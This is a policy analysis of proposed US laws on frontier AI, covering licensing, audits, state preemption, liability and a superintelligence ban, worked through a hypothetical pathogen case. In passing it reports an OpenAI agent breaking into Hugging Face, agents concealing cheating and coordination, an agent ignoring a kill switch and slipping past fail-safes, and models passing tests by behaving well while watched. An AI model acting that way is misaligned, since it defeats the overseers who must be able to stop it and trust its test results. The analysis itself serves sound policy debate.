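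How well an approval law works depends heavily on the number of evaluators. Suppose, as an invented example, that CAISI has four teams and each needs six weeks per model, which makes about 35 evaluations a year. If developers submit 40 models, at least 5 will not get a finished evaluation that year. If the law approves a model automatically when the agency misses its deadline, developers can release those 5 without one. If the law requires actual approval, the 5 join a queue. By the end of the first year, a new applicant waits about eight weeks for its evaluation to start, and after two years it waits about sixteen. A fifth team would raise capacity to 43 evaluations a year and end the backlog. The example suggests that a modest staff shortage can seriously weaken or delay review, and that more funding can fix the shortage.

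*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against having CAISI run all the evaluations because money can't immediately produce tests that nobody has invented. It recommends licensed private verifiers instead. They would lack the same tests at first, although competition among them might produce better ones sooner. Supporters of approval can answer that missing tests are a reason to keep a model off the market. Testing may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

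Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing, as Common Dreams reports, that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Developers would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A regulator could refuse a license when a test was inconclusive, but would come under enormous pressure to approve a product worth billions of dollars. A license that officials grant too easily could be worse than none if customers and courts took it as proof of safety. This seems a more serious objection than delay, because a larger budget would not solve it.

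### Political misuse

The Trump administration already decides in practice when some AI models are released. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, which it had banned from the Pentagon in February. OpenAI then agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. Companies have had to seek permission even though, as ML Strategies points out, Trump's June executive order on AI expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

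Critics fear that Congress would make this worse by giving the executive branch a formal veto. Bullock, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Licensing may be even easier to abuse, because an official can hurt a company simply by not deciding on its application, which leaves the company with no decision to appeal. Courts can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but a rival may release something better before they do. An administration could also favor a company by approving its model after a careless review.

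Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Supporters can fairly call that an advantage, because a statute can specify who decides, on what grounds and how a company can appeal. But the statute helps only if officials can't bypass it. A president could refuse to wait for the regulator and use export controls again. Anthropic's October draft would bar every other department from suspending a model and require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for an order. That gives companies strong protection, but it gives up approval before release, since the model can stay in use until the judge rules.

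A law could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, after which any application the regulator had not decided would go automatically to a judge. Officials could then no longer block a model indefinitely by ignoring its application. The developer could not release the model until the judge ruled, so a missed deadline would not amount to approval. The judge would still need a standard for deciding and would have to understand the evidence.

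### The pathogen case

In the hard case, the developer cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a pathogen. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer would give the Energy Department the model's weights and whatever else the department requested. The department's experts could run classified tests and compare the model's answers with secret information the developer has never seen, which might settle whether the model would help. If the results were inconclusive or alarming, the developer could still release the model.

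The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. An independent verification organization would probably report the same uncertainty the developer found. The regulator might then refuse approval, or approve the model on condition that the developer filter biology questions and check the identity of users who need fuller answers. Releasing the weights openly would be much harder to justify, because anyone who has them can remove the filters.

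Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would face this problem earlier, before the company used the model internally. The model would fail if the federal standard required evidence that it does not help novices. If the standard only limited test scores, the model might pass, and the commerce secretary would have to decide whether it seemed unacceptably dangerous. An inconclusive test would be a weak basis for deciding that it was. During the first 18 months, the secretary would have little more than the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A developer that finished its model in that period could probably release it.

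## Published safety plans and outside audits

Under the third approach, a developer can release a model without asking permission, but it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and let outsiders check its work. The government must justify stopping a model, so the model stays on the market when the evidence is inconclusive. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks Congress could act quickly on disclosure and outside audits because large developers and safety advocates already support them, Saxena reported.

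### The state laws

Three states have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state attorney general can sue. The law protects employees who report dangers but doesn't require an outside audit.

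New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their federal draft in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

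The federal FRONTIER Act copies much of California's law but would require developers to report more incidents. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July hurt nobody, so California could not have required a report of it as a loss of control. The federal bill would remove that condition and give developers 72 hours to report. The 72 hours would begin when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that does not notice an escape would not have to report it.

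### Three versions of the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft of 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft's main terms. Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a further revision, but not its text.

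| | June draft | H.R. 9925 (July) | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of the most powerful models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with extra duties for very large ones | No change reported |
| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audit for large developers; also a report at least every six months for very large ones | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
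| What the checks cover | Whether the developer follows its plan | The same; for very large developers, also whether the risk is acceptable | No change reported |
| Power to halt a model | None reported | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No change reported |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No change reported |
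| State laws | No state rules on model development for three years | No new state duties in three subjects, with no end date | Only weaker state laws give way |

The June draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years. Its audit and transparency rules and its freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Industry, civil society and labor groups objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

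The July bill has no expiry date and gives the government the power to halt models. It puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of rulemaking but does not include funding comparable to the June draft's $300 million. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, and titled its July statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

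The November revision responds partly to developers' growing use of AI to do AI research. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, it would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people, and would widen incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

### From following a plan to showing that it is good enough

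The July bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that departs from its framework can be fined up to $1 million a day. The yearly audit covers only whether the developer has substantially followed the framework. If the framework requires two scientists to review every biology test, and they do, the developer passes even if their reviews miss most of the danger.

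Developers would have an incentive to promise little, because a vague plan is hard to break, while a developer that commits to ambitious safeguards risks a fine whenever it falls short. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. These could counter the incentive if they specify how good the tests and safeguards must be, but they won't help much if they only list the topics a framework has to address.

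Section 5 of the bill goes further for very large developers, requiring them to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, not just whether they exist. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, shortens to "adequate mitigation" in its press release welcoming the bill. This requirement starts to turn a disclosure rule into a duty to prove adequacy, because the developer must give the organization access to its records, staff and systems, and the organization then reaches a conclusion about the risk itself.

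The additional requirement for very large developers would apply to few companies. A developer with $3 billion in revenue over three years and $12 billion in AI spending would need only the yearly compliance audit, because a developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue to qualify as very large.

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines safeguards as acceptable when they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard can allow a large risk if the anticipated benefits are also large. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The benefits are 20 times the expected loss of $1 billion, so the model would meet the standard. It would continue to do so as long as the probability of the pandemic stayed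 below 2 percent.

If a $2 million filter would halve the risk, it would prevent $500 million in expected losses, so leaving it out would be plainly unreasonable under the negligence formula in the section on the Senate proposal. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, however, the developer could leave it out, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The definition allows more risk for more useful models. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to take every precaution that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

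A verifier might reach a stricter conclusion by emphasizing the word "ensure", particularly when nobody can estimate the probability well. The bill doesn't specify whether inconclusive tests should count for or against the developer, although the under secretary could settle that by regulation. Under the bill, a verifier loses its license if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier with doubts is therefore safer putting them in its report, though it depends on the developer for its fees.

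### What happens after a bad report

A verifier that finds a serious weakness sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the under secretary the verifier's main findings and that opinion. It must also publish the report, with redactions.

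The developer does not clearly have to fix the weakness. Section 5 lists the violations that lead to a fine, including failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a deadline and misrepresenting the facts. Leaving the weakness in place is not on the list. The bill tells the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a determined official might use them to order repairs, but the developer would have a good argument that Congress had not made disobeying such an order punishable. The developer may only have to explain why it ignored the verifier's advice, even though it can be fined every day for breaking a modest promise of its own.

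If the weakness creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order also covers modified versions, so a developer cannot escape it by retraining the model slightly. Willful violation is punishable by up to ten years in prison. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, though an administration could try to get around that by giving a different reason.

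The government therefore has few ways to make a developer fix a weak safeguard before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have tools for closing gaps early. The simplest would be a rule that makes it a violation to ignore a recommended correction past a set date, with a right to appeal to the under secretary in case the verifier is wrong. That would complete the shift from disclosure to a duty to prove adequacy, because a developer would have to satisfy the verifier or the under secretary, or pay a penalty.

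The assessments might also start late or never. A very large developer has a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. If the under secretary issued the licensing rules on the 180-day deadline and granted a license that same day, the developer would have until about 18 months after the law passed to hire a verifier, and its first report could come six months later. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so an administration that opposed the law could keep the requirement from ever taking effect by licensing no verifiers.

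Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Fathom argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed test, so the law should let licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods. Both have a point. Competition can produce better tests, but if developers pick their verifiers, demanding verifiers will attract clients only if the government refuses to license lenient ones.

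### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, on Capitol Hill. Politico reported it on 16 October, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results, maintain strong security and submit to independent evaluation.

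Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the company and its models periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If evaluators found an imminent risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to CNA. An evaluator who discovered the danger in the first week of a long assessment might therefore not have to report it until the assessment was finished. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours run from the moment the verifier concludes that such a risk exists.

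Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order that takes effect immediately, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to first get an order from a federal judge in Washington.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories have done, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The judge's order is a good reason to agree with him. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The company and its critics disagree about whether the draft is strong enough to justify taking that authority away.

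### Which state laws would survive

Congress began debating whether to override state AI laws before it began debating the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in writing that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

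Technology companies want one national rule because they sell the same product in every state. Lawmakers introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which frontier safety laws are a small part. Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, which is a fair concern about rules for everyday AI products but hardly applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion developing AI.

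State lawmakers answer that Congress has not protected anyone yet. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI". eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft as freezing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said this would cover a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. The signers feared that companies would use such broad language in court to attack other state measures.

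The July bill narrowed the override to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The bill named no state law, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The bill's own wording is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A court might take "new" to mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state adds after the federal law passes. Under the second interpretation, California could keep enforcing SB 53.

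A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, also warns that developers might persuade a court that compulsory disclosure violates their freedom of speech, as technology companies have argued against other state laws. If the court struck down the federal transparency duties but left the override of state laws in force, neither federal nor state law would require the disclosures. The post says one sentence tying the override to the federal duties would fix this, and a sponsor seems to have little reason to refuse.

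Trahan's November revision would reverse the July bill's approach. Her summary calls for "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force. This would also reduce the danger the forum post describes, because if the federal law's disclosure rules were struck down, a state disclosure law would be more protective and would still apply. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way.

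Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem that somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. A law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. California allows 15 days to report an incident and the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, but a state with a longer deadline could also require reports of smaller incidents. A court comparing whole laws might uphold that state's law or discard it. Comparing them provision by provision would be easier, since a developer could follow both the shorter deadline and the broader definition of an incident.

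A floor would also let states go further than the FRONTIER Act. The July bill would bar states from requiring developers to get outside certification or approval of their catastrophic-risk safeguards before releasing a model, but the November revision would apparently let states require this. A developer selling nationwide would then have to satisfy the strictest large state, which is roughly what industry hoped a federal law would prevent. The change makes the bill more useful to people who expect Congress to do too little, but gives industry and Obernolte much less reason to support it.

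### The pathogen case

The developer in the hard case has tests that neither show nor rule out that its model would help a novice make a pathogen. Under SB 53, whether it could release the model would depend largely on what it had promised in its safety framework. If the framework allows release unless tests show a dangerous ability, the developer may go ahead. If tests must first rule the ability out, it must wait or change the framework and publish its reasons. The June draft would have worked much the same way, with an auditor checking afterward that the developer had followed its plan.

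H.R. 9925 would require the developer to publish its risk assessment and the results by the time it releases the model, with redactions where details could help an attacker. A very large developer's verifier would also have to weigh the model's benefits against the risk. The verifier might find the safeguards adequate if the company filters biology questions and monitors users, or it might report a weakness because nobody has measured how much the model helps. Neither conclusion would block the release. The verifier would not have to report before the release, because its reports may be six months apart.

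If the company later published the model's weights, it would have to publish a new assessment, but it still wouldn't need permission. The secretary could suspend the model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and an inconclusive test is weak evidence of that. For the same reason, the evaluators under Anthropic's draft would probably have nothing to report to the Commerce Department, so no judge would hear the case. As far as anyone has reported, the November revision would not change the outcome under federal law, but a state could require the developer to resolve the uncertainty before releasing the model there.

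## Liability after harm, and outright bans

Congress could also let developers release any system and hold them liable for harm afterward, or it could ban certain systems outright. Neither rule requires a developer to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Under liability law, courts would consider the model's safety only after someone was hurt, and a ban would apply whatever evidence of safety the developer had.

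### Who proves what in a lawsuit

Under any of the usual liability rules, the person suing has to prove that the AI system harmed them. The rules differ on whether it matters how careful the developer was and, if so, who has to prove it.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | What the developer can do | Result if nobody can tell whether the developer was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm, its cause, and a lack of reasonable care | Dispute the evidence | Developer wins |
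| Rebuttable presumption of fault | Harm and its cause | Prove that it took reasonable care | Developer pays |
| Strict liability | Harm and its cause, and for products usually a defect | Dispute the cause or the defect; care is no defense | Care makes no difference |

Negligence is the ordinary American liability rule, and Learned Hand's formula is its best-known test. A presumption of fault comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer, although the developer would bear it only in court, after the harm. Congress would have to word the presumption carefully, because under the Federal Rules of Evidence a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. A developer could defeat it by offering some evidence of care, and the injured person would then have to persuade the jury that the developer was negligent.

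Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so the company pays for the damage even if it was careful. In an essay on Lau and colleagues' July reading list, Keith Porcaro calls advanced AI "ultrahazardous", an older legal term for the same category. Strict liability for products requires proof of a defect, which brings back much of the argument about what a reasonable company would have done.

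People can already sue AI developers under these rules. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman claims that a chatbot altered photographs to make sexually explicit images of her. She sued the developer for negligence and strict liability but did not sue the users who typed the prompts.

### The liability bills

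The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. It would cover almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, not just frontier models. The person suing would have the burden of persuasion, by a preponderance of the evidence, and could win in any of four ways:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
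- It did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way. This is strict liability, so the developer pays even if it took "all possible care".

In a design case, the injured person would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is hard for someone who has never seen inside a frontier model. But the bill does not require the person to describe an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and it lets a jury infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That inference will not help much with a new kind of disaster, because nobody knows what ordinarily causes it.

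The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it never meant to build a dangerous ability. A system that violated a safety law would be considered defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, but compliance would not guarantee a defense. So if Congress passed both this bill and a safety statute, a developer that ignored the statute would find lawsuits much harder to win.

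But the bill is better suited to products than to escaped agents. Its tests for a defect apply to the system as it was when sold or distributed, and the July break-in at Hugging Face involved a prototype that OpenAI had never released. Three later proposals deal more directly with agents. The 7 October draft of Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees lawsuits as an addition to audits, not a replacement.

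The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI did not intend the break-in and Hugging Face was a third party. The bill's sponsors should specify whether a developer that took reasonable care would still have to pay. If not, injured people would again have to argue over whether the developer had been careful enough. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could presumably adopt stricter rules.

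Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would face criminal as well as civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison.

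The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, VentureBeat (2025) reported. This kind of protection could work as a burden-of-proof rule if developers had to show that their safeguards were adequate before receiving it. Disclosure alone is a weak requirement, because a developer can accurately describe a dangerous model.

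### When the developer cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), based on four factors. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that a combination is often best.

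Liability does well on all four when a chatbot defames someone. The developer can pay, and the victim knows whom to sue. But a firm worth $100 billion that causes a catastrophe with $1 trillion in harm can pay at most a tenth of it. If the probability of that catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected payment is $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying for society, but the firm would lose $200 million by buying it.

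Some developers are now worth much more than $100 billion. Charlie Bullock, in a post reproduced by Common Dreams (2026), calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. But such a company could pay less in damages than its valuation suggests, because most of its value comes from profits investors expect from future models. If a court held it responsible for a pandemic, much of that value would disappear when victims needed compensation.

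One reply is to require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would charge careless developers more and would want evidence of safety before writing a policy, so they would in effect impose the burden of proof that Congress had left out. But insurers can cover only limited losses. Congress has required owners of nuclear reactors to carry insurance since 1957, and one plant's policy plus the pool all owners pay into now covers about $16 billion, less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

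Law professor Gabriel Weil gives a more ambitious reply in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 near misses happen for every $1 trillion catastrophe. The firm worth $100 billion would leave $900 billion unpaid after the catastrophe, so courts would add $9 billion to the damages for each near miss, making the firm pay the full cost of the risk while it still could.

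Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000, the right addition would be $900 million. The awards might also be unconstitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million in damage, $9 billion is 900 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple will survive. A penalty set by Congress would be more likely to be upheld.

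The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem by letting the person suing recover from the deployer, the business or person who used or operated the system, if the developer is insolvent. A deployer such as a hospital could hardly pay for the damage from a pandemic either, but it might insist on seeing a developer's insurance before buying a system. The prison sentences that Hawley and Murphy propose for hacking might be a stronger deterrent because they do not depend on the company's wealth, although prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

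Critics of liability also distrust juries. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, describes a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product an unlikely carcinogen. Ball finds it strange that juries overrule expert regulators. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the example is less one-sided than he suggests. His point still has some force for AI, where a jury would judge tests that experts dispute.

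### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop developers from building the most dangerous AI systems, rather than make them pay for harm afterward. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Two weeks later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced, while Common Dreams reports that they introduced it in September.

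*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. The definition covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, penalties the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway.

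The sponsors base their case for a ban on developers' lack of control over AI. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. A developer in that position cannot offer a regulator convincing evidence of safety. Westover and Sheffield's objection to case-by-case approval supports the same conclusion, though they were responding to Amodei's outline.

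This problem is worse when a system can hide what it does. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating and coordination in July, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Suppose that, before testing, a new system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If a safe system passes the test 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one passes 90 percent of the time because it behaves well while people watch, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 19 percent. A developer could present hundreds of pages of such results without showing that its system is safe.

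This is a strong argument for refusing to accept today's tests, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because better tests might distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

### Bans that end and bans that don't

A ban on superintelligence that lifts when someone shows it is safe is a burden-of-proof rule. The standard of proof is very high, and no one may build superintelligence until it is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for such a ban, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike a license, this rule applies before development and to a whole class of systems. It also gives companies that want to build superintelligence a reason to fund safety research, which a permanent ban does not.

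In practice, a permanent ban differs only somewhat from a ban with a condition, because any later Congress could repeal it. The burden would fall on those seeking repeal to persuade the House, 60 senators and a president, which they might do with good evidence or by lobbying. A ban with a condition has the advantage of specifying the required evidence in advance, but companies would press constantly for someone to declare the condition met.

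The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause could therefore end without anyone having shown that the models are safe. Similarly, an earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI.

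Such a pause could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010 and did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. But an administration that wanted AI development to continue would have a strong reason to set up the agency quickly.

### The kill switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to have the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would not ban any models or require developers to show that their models are safe. Its requirement is fixed and technical, so an inspector could check compliance with a drill. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in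 annual revenue from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power.

The homeland security secretary could order a company to use these controls after a "covered incident". The term includes interfering with a shutdown, hiding an ability from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophe in most of the bills. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

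Lieu defends the bill by pointing to the June export order against Anthropic, when officials had to improvise and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or restoring an earlier version.

A shutdown requirement has three gaps. First, a model might not obey. One OpenAI agent ignored a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A drill with a cooperative model would not have revealed that. Second, somebody has to notice the problem, and Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Third, a developer cannot shut down copies that other people run from published weights. The requirement still seems worth having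 because it is inexpensive and clear, but it cannot replace evidence about what a model will do.

### Definition, enforcement and foreign competition

It is unclear exactly what the Sanders–Casar ban covers. Models on the market already match many people at writing, programming and examinations, so a prosecutor could argue that they are illegal now. A company could argue that no system will ever meet the ban's definition. The announcement also lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those banned, but the summary describes the agency supervising the removal of that ability. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in a test would not know whether it could fix the fault under supervision or had to report a crime.

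The Institute for Security and Technology, criticizing a different federal framework, warned that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement. It added that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents count. Supporters can reply that the pause would stop development well before a system reached the disputed threshold for superintelligence. That reply works only if "advanced" AI is defined more clearly than superintelligence, for example by a limit on training computation.

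A computation limit would also make the ban easier to enforce, at least until training methods improved. Large training runs need data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. The order to destroy a superintelligence would be harder to carry out, because officials would need to know that no copy remained.

In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its domestic ban would not wait for other countries to agree. Supporters can fairly answer that losing control of an American system would be no better than losing control of a foreign one. Still, if foreign developers carried on, a US ban would mainly gain time, and its value would depend on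 how far behind they were and how governments used that time. Lau and colleagues report that more than 1,100 people from the leading AI companies signed a petition in July for an international effort to build tools to pace AI development. Without such tools, countries could not check that others had stopped.

### The pathogen case

Under any of the liability bills, the developer in the hard case could release its model without anyone's permission. If an attacker later used the model to start an epidemic, the victims would have to prove that it had helped, perhaps using logs of the attacker's conversations on the developer's servers. If the attacker had run the model's published weights on his own computer, there might be no logs.

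The inconclusive test would hurt the developer in court because it shows that the company could foresee the misuse. Under the AI LEAD Act, victims could claim that the design was negligent or that the system was unreasonably dangerous when misused. But the developer would still have too little incentive to wait. In the Senate proposal's example, where a disaster could cause a $1 trillion loss, a delay costing $300 million was worthwhile if it cut the probability of disaster by more than 3 in 10,000. A developer worth $100 billion could lose no more than that, so it would wait only if the delay cut the probability by more than 3 in 1,000, or 6 in 1,000 if victims had only an even chance of proving their case.

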